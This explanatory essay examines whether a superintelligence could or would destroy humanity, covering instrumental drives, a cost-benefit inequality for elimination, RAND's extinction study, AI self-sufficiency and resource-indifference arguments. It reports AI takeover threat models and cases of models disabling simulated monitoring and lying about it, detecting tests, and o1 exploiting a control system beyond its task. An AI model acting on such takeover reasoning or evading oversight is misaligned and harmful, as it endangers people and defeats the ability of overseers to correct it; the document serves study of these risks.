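# Whether a superintelligence could or would destroy other intelligent life

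## The question and the choices open to a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI agent, or a group of AI agents acting as one, that far exceeds humans at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. Nobody has built one yet. Since the 2000s, philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued about how such an agent would treat other intelligent beings: the humans who built it, rival AI systems, and any civilisations on other planets. The outcome they discuss most is that the agent would destroy those beings.

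A superintelligence would destroy other intelligent life only if it could and chose to, and each of these claims needs its own argument. Whether it could depends on weapons, defences, distance and how hard it is to reach the last survivors. Whether it would choose to depends on what it wants and what it would lose by killing them. France, for example, could quickly conquer Luxembourg but has no reason to. Ability can still affect choice, because an agent that expects to lose a war has less reason to start one.

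### Goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent can be highly intelligent without being wise or kind. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and claims that more or less any level of it can go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence might care only about calculating digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open how likely developers are to build any of them.

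An AI system is misaligned when its goals give no weight, or the wrong weight, to what humans value. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses the strictest version, in which the system gives human welfare zero weight.

An agent's instrumental goals are a better guide to how it would treat its neighbours than a final goal such as calculating pi, which reveals little about this. Instrumental goals are things, such as resources or survival, that an agent wants because they help with almost any other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated the idea with a chess robot in a 2008 conference talk, later published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The robot wants only to play and win chess. It can't play while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computers would help its chess, so it has a reason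 to take them, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in the process. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) had already called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in advanced AI systems of any design, unless the designers worked to counteract them.

Bostrom accepts most of this but dislikes the word "drive", since people file tax returns without feeling any urge to. He also extends the reasoning to an agent that wants just 32 paperclips, which could make them and then keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. It would stop only if it had something better to do or if checking had some disadvantage for it.

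None of this alone gives a superintelligence a reason to kill anyone. Bostrom concludes that an agent that calculates pi would destroy humans if it expected to calculate more digits that way than by continuing to cooperate with them. Whether it would expect that depends on its situation.

The simplest case is a superintelligence without rivals. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A superintelligence or a democratic world government could be a singleton, but not if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. Bostrom's argument that an agent would have reason to gather unlimited resources applies best to a singleton. He concedes that if an agent suspects it has powerful rivals, strategy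 complicates its reasons in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

### Takeover and extinction

Elimination here means the death of all members of a rival intelligence, whether on purpose or as a side effect. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers a slightly wider class of events, those that kill all or almost all humans.

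Disempowerment is the permanent loss of control over one's own future, and it can happen without anyone dying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Under this definition, people who hand decisions to machines but can still change the rules are not disempowered.

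Displacement is slower and requires no attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which human labour's share of income gradually falls towards zero while investments, government payments or a basic income keep people comfortable. Output grows, but more and more of it serves the AI systems' own operations, and people have less and less say in what the economy makes. Displacement becomes disempowerment when people can no longer reverse it. They may not let it get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, finds that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In one future it describes, AI systems come to run society and nobody challenges them. But people who lose influence over decades have time to notice and object, which a sudden seizure of power would not give them.

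These distinctions matter when reading forecasts. In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had just joined OpenAI's board, warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the transition, and said that even if they survived, human self-determination would end.

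That is a forecast of disempowerment with a serious risk of mass death. The subtitle of Wells's article, that AI "will probably kill most of us", goes further. Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, but the most likely of many causes can still be well below 50% likely. A few days later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he again gave a figure for takeover, putting the risk for the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence within that year at roughly one in three if developers do not slow down.

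Estimating the chance of extinction from an AI takeover also requires the chance that everyone dies if a takeover happens. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts that chance at about 25% in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected toll to roughly half of everyone alive. Multiplying that 25% by Christiano's 50% chance of takeover gives about a one in eight chance of extinction. This is only an illustration, because the two men define takeover differently (Greenblatt leaves out power that AI systems gain through honest trade) and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

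In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between, because humans would fight back as industry expanded over them. If he is right, Greenblatt's average describes an unlikely outcome.

Estimates based on historical analogies also show a gap between loss of control and extinction. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked at cases that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how he combined them, the average estimate was about 0.03% to 4% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070, and 16% to 26% for the share of current human resources that might pass to AI control. The analogies are loose and the work predates today's systems, so the figures themselves deserve little trust. The gap between them is harder to dismiss,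 because in history losing control to a stronger party has been far more common than dying out.

### Five options

A superintelligence that meets weaker beings can do one of five things, or several in turn.

- Ignore them and get on with its own projects. This may not be safe for the weaker side. A road crew that drains a marsh has nothing against the frogs.
- Trade with them, paying for what it wants.
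- Tax them or force them to work, which keeps them alive and productive while it takes part of what they make.
- Disempower them by removing their means of resistance and of running their own affairs.
- Eliminate them.

Thompson studies the choice between trading and taking. In his example, an AI system wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. The AI does better by stealing the zinc than by buying it, unless humans can punish the theft and would find it worthwhile to do so. Thompson then weakens the humans step by step. In his model, the worst outcome requires three things at once: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot flee to a competing one, and the AI cares little about the future. Great power and no concern for human welfare are not enough to produce that outcome. The result assumes that humans make something the AI wants, but a superintelligence with better factories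 of its own might not want anything they make.

An agent may also change its choice, trading while it is weak and stopping when it is strong, so its earlier good conduct would be poor evidence of what it will do later. Bostrom uses his pi example to show that an agent that cooperates for instrumental reasons will stop when those reasons no longer apply.

### When elimination pays

The considerations for and against killing fit into one inequality. Elimination pays when

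R + H > K + qL + V

The left side is what the agent gains and the right side is what it loses, both measured in whatever the agent cares about, such as money or digits of pi. A farmer faces the same calculation when a beaver dam has flooded a corner of his field and he is thinking of having the beavers trapped. The amounts below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning for a superintelligence | The farmer's case | Amount |
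|---|---|---|---|
| R | Value of the resources freed | Dry land to plant | $3,000 |
| H | Value of the threat removed | No risk of the dam bursting onto his barn | $1,000 |
| K | Cost of the attack | The trapper's fee | $500 |
| q | Chance of retaliation | Chance that a wildlife officer finds out | 20% |
| L | Loss that retaliation would bring | The fine | $10,000 |
| V | What the others are worth alive | Pond water in a dry summer | $2,500 |

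Trapping the beavers would gain the farmer $4,000. It would cost him $5,000: $500 for the trapper, $2,000 for the risk of a fine (20% of $10,000) and $2,500 for the water. He therefore leaves them alone. If the officer retires and the chance of a fine drops to 5%, the cost falls to $3,500 and trapping becomes worthwhile, even though the farmer feels the same about beavers.

So far the farmer has compared trapping only with doing nothing. For $600 he could instead run a pipe through the dam. If this dried out $2,000 worth of land, ended the danger to the barn and left him enough water for the summer, he would come out $2,400 ahead, compared with $500 from trapping with the officer gone. A superintelligence would have to make the same comparison, so each term in the inequality should measure the difference between elimination and the best of the other four options. If disarming humans removes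 nearly all the threat they pose, killing them adds very little to H.

The inequality also assumes that the attack succeeds. An attack with an even chance of working is worth only about half of R + H, so whether a superintelligence would attack depends partly on whether it could succeed.

Greater power pushes the sum in both directions. A stronger agent can attack more easily and has less retaliation to fear, so K and qL shrink. It probably has less use for the others' work, so V shrinks too. But the others also threaten it less, which lowers H. If one side is overwhelmingly powerful and the other is helpless, most of the terms may be close to zero, in which case small differences in R or V determine the result.

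All this assumes an agent without moral concern for others. An agent with some concern would see the deaths themselves as bad. According to the Redwood Research notes, even a very slight concern could be enough to stop an AI's industry from killing people as a by-product, because the AI would give up so little by sparing them. An agent could also actively want humans dead, which Greenblatt thinks is unlikely but not impossible.

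### Three kinds of rival

The values of the terms depend on the rival. Humans hold the Earth's resources today and would be the first to resist. Once a superintelligence had secured its position, humans might have few weapons that could hurt it, and they might threaten it mostly by being able to build another superintelligence.

Another AI system could be nearly equal to the superintelligence. It might copy itself, plan just as well and strike back hard, so H and L can both be large. It could also offer more in trade than humans can.

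Civilisations elsewhere are the hardest to judge, since nobody knows whether there are any. Bostrom expects a singleton to spread through space with self-copying probes if the region is uninhabited, which would require building and launching only one successful probe. If others had settled the region first, a latecomer might find nothing left to claim. Bostrom also notes that many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. At that distance, they could not attack one another, exchange payments or retaliate.

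## Whether it could kill every human

A superintelligence that wanted to eliminate humanity could win every battle and still fail. It would have to reach more than eight billion people on every continent, including any who saw the attack coming and hid. It would also need a way to keep its own machines running with nobody left to repair them.

### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a study by the American research institute RAND, examines whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would want to. A collapse of civilisation with survivors did not count. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They were sceptical at the outset, he writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which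 AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too scattered. One convincing scenario would refute it.

Killing almost everyone is far easier than killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, as Vermeer points out, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. An attack that spared one person in a million would still leave about 8,000, though they might never find one another if they were scattered in groups of ten. But survival would not be random. Villages on remote islands and crews at polar stations would cut off contact at the first news of a plague, so the last survivors would be the people hardest to reach.

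RAND's team examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate. It all but ruled out extinction by nuclear war. Even if an AI somehow launched all of the little over 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, the team expected some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the long winter that followed. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

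Pathogens were harder to judge. The team could neither establish that they were a likely extinction threat nor rule it out, according to passages of the study in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer's own article states the risk more strongly, calling a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is again the communities that isolate themselves. An AI would have to find and kill them by other means after the first wave of deaths had wrecked the economy it depended on.

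Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND's researchers accepted this as a true extinction threat, though somebody would have to run a chemical industry of that size without international monitors noticing and stopping it. They also said they could not tell what AI would contribute.

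RAND's team therefore reached a narrower conclusion than the hypothesis it set out to test. In all three cases, extinction was implausible unless an actor was trying to cause it, and that actor would have to overcome large constraints. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep working without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

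But according to the study, an attacker could combine several methods, so that no single one had to be almost perfectly lethal, and a small surviving population would be badly placed to withstand the next natural disaster. The finding about intent applies only to the routes RAND examined. It does not cover an AI-run industry that grows until it crowds people out, which could happen without anyone planning an attack.

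### After control is lost

A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to draw public attention to extinction risks, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The Observatory objects that nothing would confine an advanced AI to three methods, and that a team of humans cannot list everything a far more capable agent might think of. That is true, so RAND's study sets no upper limit on the danger. But the same objection could easily be made to any list, and the post does not describe a fourth way of killing everyone. A commenter under the post answered that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools and that a critic ought to give an example.

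Its other objection, that an AI could take control without first killing everyone, is stronger. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects, because they only need to break the resistance. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population by the Observatory's estimate. An AI might need even less force if it could shape what people believed or hire them with stolen money. Once in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". In reply to the commenter, the Observatory adds that there would be no hurry, since the AI could have billions of years.

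Rotterdam is a weak example. The Dutch army had already been losing for days, and Britain lost a larger share of its people to bombing and fought on. The Dutch also expected most of their people to survive an occupation. People who believed the conqueror meant to kill them all would have had much less to lose by fighting. The occupation lasted only five years because outside allies ended it, and humanity as a whole would have no such allies.

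The argument about time does not depend on Rotterdam, though. It changes how much each of RAND's four requirements matters.

| What the AI needs | While people can still respond | After they have lost control |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of extinction | Must have it | Must still have it |
| Control of physical systems | Must win it against defenders | Already has it |
| Persuasion and concealment | Must hide its plans until too late | Has little left to hide |
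| Ability to run without people | Must have it before the attack | Can take its time to build it |

The commenter complained that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to ways of killing everyone. The question is different. RAND studied an attack on a world where people can still quarantine themselves, monitors can notice strange factories, and soldiers can cut cables. The Observatory starts from a world where such responses have already failed. Isolated villages are a serious obstacle to an AI with a few weeks before its power fails, but hardly to one with centuries and no opposition.

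Neither RAND nor the Observatory gives a probability for the takeover itself. The Observatory concedes that this step is speculative and that calculation would do little to settle it. Its argument shows that extinction would be easy after a takeover, so RAND's constraints cannot be counted against both the takeover and the killing.

A complete takeover would make killing everyone easy (K and qL), but humans would then pose little threat (H), so the AI would need some other reason to kill them. Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover is a guess about whether the AI would have such a reason.

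### Running without people

The computers that run AI systems need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people run the industries that supply these. According to The Sociable, this infrastructure would almost certainly stop working in RAND's pandemic scenario once enough people had died.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone in January 2026 that makes the condition precise. An AI population is self-sufficient if the AI systems, with their chips, factories and robots, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, they would have to maintain power plants and buildings. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. Later they would have to find substitutes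 for materials that ran short and protect themselves against events such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra cares about this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. Most goals give an agent a reason to stay in operation, as Omohundro's chess robot illustrates, so this should restrain most agents. It would not restrain an agent that overestimated what its robots could do, or one that could achieve its goal by dying.

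RAND's reason concerns the AI's ability to finish killing everyone. If its power failed halfway through, some people would survive, even if the AI did not mind being switched off. This holds for pathogens, because isolated communities would still have to be hunted down. It is less convincing for geoengineering, because the gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years after the machines that made them stopped.

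In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed. Even 80 million would be only 1% of the people alive. If that estimate is right, this dependence gives an AI a reason to spare only the technicians and whoever feeds them. The true number is probably higher, because supply chains are long and spread out. Lee's example is a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work, but somebody still has to be at that particular mine to do the other 1%.

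The number of people an AI would need should also fall as automation spreads. Cotra argues that once it is down to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could do what the machines can't. Lee partly agrees. He thinks an AI could direct a whole society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, and he hopes nobody would tolerate such an arrangement.

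An AI could therefore take control of the world while it still needed human workers. Its dependence on them is a strong barrier to extinction, a much weaker one to mass death, and possibly no barrier to disempowerment. How much the workers would be worth to it depends on comparative advantage.

### How soon machines could manage alone

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of her January 2026 article, and more likely than not within ten. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of one within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

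They disagree mostly about robot bodies. Lee has reported on robots for years and has seen them spread more slowly than he expected from the prototypes. Six years ago he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thinks robot hands are far behind human hands and that robots wear out too fast. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor grinds down is a poor replacement for a person, who can work for decades and whose cut finger heals.

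Cotra suspects poor control limits humanoid robots more than poor bodies do. If that is right, better AI would make existing designs useful and give companies a reason to build many more. She also thinks a very capable AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-copying machines more like living cells. Lee does not dismiss this but expects it could take decades.

An AI that killed every human might also lack the knowledge to keep making chips. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know about particular machines has never been written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply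 is persuasive if the training happens while the workers are still there to learn from, but less so if the AI attacks early and has to learn chip-making without them.

Estimates of industrial growth suggest that the change could be quick once it began. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a path that starts with AI directing human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work. With all thinking automated and today's physical technology, the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

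Cotra and Lee can reach estimates decades apart for the same robots, depending on whether the number of robots doubles every year or every six years. Suppose the world starts with 10,000 useful humanoid robots and needs 100 million, the lower end of Lee's range. That takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 13 years at one a year and 80 years at one every six. This is a rough calculation, because human-built factories could speed up the early doublings and specialised machines could do much of the work.

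AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure by another method. It uses input-output tables, the US government's accounts of what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the labour. Physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. The calculation assumes that AI capable of mental work could soon do physical work as well, which Lee disputes. It is better evidence of how fast the economy would grow after full automation than of when full automation will arrive.

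This could happen without any AI plotting it. One theme of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview about the same estimate, is that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold growth back. Cotra likewise expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as fast as they can because it saves money. If so, people would themselves remove the protection that comes from AI needing human workers, one factory at a time. Cotra wants someone to count each year how many humans the AI supply chain still needs.

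### Present systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current AI systems could not cause a loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no practical way to regain it. More than 100 independent experts wrote the report, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It surveys evidence up to December 2025.

The gap was widest in long-term planning. AI agents lost track of long tasks and coped badly with surprises. They could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks needed to rent them. Other abilities were more advanced. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software. An OpenAI model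 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear how much the need for equipment and materials still held back someone with harmful intentions.

Findings like these can become outdated within a year. The length of task that agents can finish alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that pace it would have roughly tripled in the year to December 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, still concludes that AI is "not there yet" and would have to get much better at planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. It also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. Tests may miss some of what models can do, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

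An AI that killed every human would have to be self-sufficient to survive, so forecasts of extinction should be consistent with forecasts of self-sufficiency. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10% over the next decade, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). If Cotra is right that self-sufficient AI is slightly more likely than not by then, Hubinger's estimate requires about one in five of those futures to end in extinction. If Lee is right that AI has less than a 10% chance of being self-sufficient even in twenty years, Hubinger's estimate is too high unless a human uses AI as a weapon to kill everyone, or the AI destroys itself as well.

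## Killing from indifference, for resources

A superintelligence would not have to dislike people to kill them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". His colleague Nate Soares spelled out the reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). It rests on four premises:

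1. More matter and energy always help the AI reach its goals, at least a little.
2. Humans occupy or depend on some of the matter and energy within its reach.
3. The AI gives human lives no weight.
4. Taking what humans have yields more than it costs.

If all four are true, the AI takes the resources and the humans die.

A common objection is that Earth has few resources compared with the rest of the solar system, so the AI could leave it alone and mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that the AI can take both, and that forests, crops and bodies are worth taking if they contain more energy than the AI would spend collecting them. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there in a day. If so, the living world holds about as much energy as Earth receives from the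 Sun in ten days, which the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. Living matter would therefore be useful as fuel mainly to an AI that had not yet left Earth.

An AI that ignored living things could still kill them by taking the Sun's light. It might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light. If the collectors were between the Sun and Earth, Earth would freeze unless the AI let some light through.

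This argument relies only on the resources term (R) in the inequality from the first section. If a complete takeover has brought the other terms close to zero, any gain in resources is enough. The argument is therefore hard to rebut if the AI is perfectly indifferent, but an equally tiny reason to spare people would reverse the result.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky worked out how tiny the gain would be in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and who think the size of the solar system will protect Earth. The share of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

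πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky puts the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, which Arnault could easily afford to send you but won't.

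Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to show that being rich does not give anyone a reason to spend money on a goal they don't have. He grants that Arnault has done some good in the world and could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one. But Arnault would run out of money before buying three billion randomly chosen things at $77 each, and there are far more possible purchases than that.

The comparison is unfair to humans in one way. Eight billion people could each ask Arnault for $77, and paying them all would cost more than $600 billion, whereas there is only one Earth. But this difference helps humans only if the AI sees something special about Earth. An indifferent AI would have no more reason to let sunlight through to Earth than to Mars, which receives even less of it.

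MIRI's essay also rejects the hope, based on comparative advantage, that humans could buy their sunlight. It defends the premise that some AI would want all the light it could get. Yudkowsky writes that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that an AI with modest wants might build a helper whose wants were not modest. He also argues that if training gave an AI a hundred different wants, more energy would probably serve at least one of them a little better, however much the AI already had.

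His example is o1, a model OpenAI tested in 2024. Testers asked it to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a badly secured control system and used it to start a fresh copy of the program, set to print the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence of an unlimited appetite, since o1 had nothing left to do once it had the text. The argument about a hundred wants is more relevant, though it is a guess about how training shapes goals. Even an unlimited want can have diminishing returns, so the last billionth of the Sun's light could be worth less to the AI than almost anything else it cares about.

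### How weak a preference would be enough

Paul Christiano made the best-known reply in a long comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Yudkowsky's figure lies inside that range, but Christiano draws a different conclusion from it. He argues that the gain is so small that even a very weak preference about whether humans live or die will outweigh it.

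For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences would probably be messy, like people's, and that there are many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it.

A reader who commented on the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that loses one point for every living human it kills, gains 1,000 points from each star it uses itself, and gains 10 points from each star it gives to humans. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, as much as it would gain from using eight million stars, so it would give up the Sun rather than kill everyone if it had to choose. But it would never give humans a star of their own, because it would lose 990 points and save nobody,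 so humans would survive but stay disempowered.

Soares doubts that such a preference would arise by luck. He thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about people, and to keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as giving it human values outright. Christiano's main evidence comes from a single species, humans, that cares a little about weaker beings, and this kindness may have come from a history that AI training doesn't repeat. But developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for helping people, which should make them more likely than a randomly chosen mind to care somewhat about humans.

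Human behaviour also shows that a weak preference gives little protection when acting on it requires a larger sacrifice. People spend much more than a trillionth of their income on animal welfare, yet they kill tens of billions of animals a year for food. Christiano's argument therefore depends on sparing humans taking as few resources as he thinks.

### When Earth is all it has

An AI that has just taken over has nearly all its mines, factories and power stations on Earth, where people also live. Farmland and pasture alone cover more than a third of the world's land. Leaving people alone at this stage could mean giving up a large part of the AI's resources. The figure of one part in 2.2 billion applies only once the AI has a Dyson sphere.

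Heat would also be a problem well before the AI captured the Sun. Christiano thinks industrial by-products are a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. Almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If machines gave off a tenth of what the planet absorbs, the average temperature would rise by six or seven degrees Celsius, even before extra water vapour trapped more heat. Energy use would have to grow 600-fold to reach that point. This would take a little over nine years at one doubling a year, the pace that some estimates in the previous section suggest for a fully automated economy.

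This rough calculation applies to nuclear power, fossil fuels or energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the planet anyway, but they take up land. Ryan Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, imagines industry growing until it boils the oceans, though people would die of heat and hunger long before that.

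An AI could cause deaths of this kind without attacking anyone, just by continuing to build. To keep people alive, it would have to limit its industry on Earth, move that industry into space sooner or put people somewhere cool, and each of these would slow it down.

If the AI left half of Earth's resources to humans and its industry doubled every year, it would begin expanding into space with half as many machines and be delayed by about a year. But Christiano guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a month.

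A patient AI would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth. Earth is nearly everything the AI has at first, so sparing it would slow the AI down, perhaps by a month or even a year. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach so slowly that a year's delay would lose the AI only about one part in several billion of everything it could ever use. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would reduce that total by well under a billionth.

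According to Greenblatt, this reasoning can fail in three ways. One is that the AI may be impatient. If it values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait, it loses nearly 1% of the total from a month's delay, which is almost ten million times as much as a billionth. A weak preference for human survival would not outweigh that loss. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to seize power, since most of the benefits come late, and more likely to accept a deal.

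Several AIs may also be racing one another. If two of them double their industry every year and one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. That could decide a war, even though the delay would make no difference to them collectively. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of pure indifference. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the winner would have no need to hurry, and sparing people would again require little sacrifice.

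Finally, the AI may never act on a weak preference to spare others. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work. You might sincerely want the worms on your drive to survive the rain and still never go out to move them. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this than people are, but he doesn't rule out that it would neglect a preference it really has.

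### What the AI would want to keep

An AI that slightly preferred humans to exist might not prefer to leave them as they are. It could save a lot of resources by keeping them in a form that needs fewer, and the weaker its preference, the more the savings would matter. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would be enough for everyone. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The table lists Greenblatt's estimates.

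| What the AI keeps | Share of its eventual resources | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably less than a billionth | Any say in what happens elsewhere |
| Living people in shelters | Less than for Earth | The natural world and most of their freedom |
| People as software, copied from scans of their brains | Perhaps a trillionth or less | Their bodies |

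Greenblatt counts the last of these as death unless the person agrees to it, or would agree after thinking it over. An AI with a very weak preference might not make that distinction.

Soares goes further and expects the AI to change people too. In his reply to Christiano, he points out that humans who decided to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, or adjust the landscape to their own taste. The nature they preserved would then be quite different from what they had found. An AI that treated humans the same way might end up with "a facsimile of humanity". He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doesn't count creating improved copies as survival.

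The reader who gave the points example has a similar worry about training. Developers reward AI systems partly for pleasing people, so an AI might end up with praise as a goal, and crude simulated humans who praised it all day would supply that praise using fewer resources than real humans.

Christiano replied in a later exchange that this makes ordinary kindness look stranger than it is. He argued that most people will try something else if the person they are trying to help hates the help. They don't need a complete theory of what is good for someone to avoid killing them, and humans, unlike fish or cattle, could tell an AI what they object to. Soares partly conceded the point and became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with random goals would keep existing humans and warp them, rather than kill them.

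Christiano's reply works if the AI cares about what the people now alive want, but not if it cares about smiling faces, human-shaped bodies or the number of minds that pass some test for being human. Training could produce any of these goals, and they might look the same while the AI's power was still limited, because the easiest way to satisfy any of them would then be to treat real people well.

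### How much the estimates differ

Assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over, Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. The motive could be their own preference or an outside incentive, such as a trade with aliens who care about humans. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for reasons such as impatience or a race. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

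He also sees a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more than that, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive, which slightly improves humanity's odds. He puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at about 25%, and that it kills everyone at about 15%. Industrial growth therefore accounts for more than half of the 25% chance of extinction that he gives for a takeover. The rest comes from AIs that kill people to win or keep power, or because they want them dead.

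The 85% is the most important figure and the most disputed. Christiano, considering only the AI's own preferences, could accept a probability as low as 50% that it cares a little, but not 10%. The reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes gives 10% to 15%, almost all of it for incentives that involve aliens. He gives only 1% to a preference left over from training, arguing that if training had gone well enough to make the AI really care about humans, the AI probably would not have taken over.

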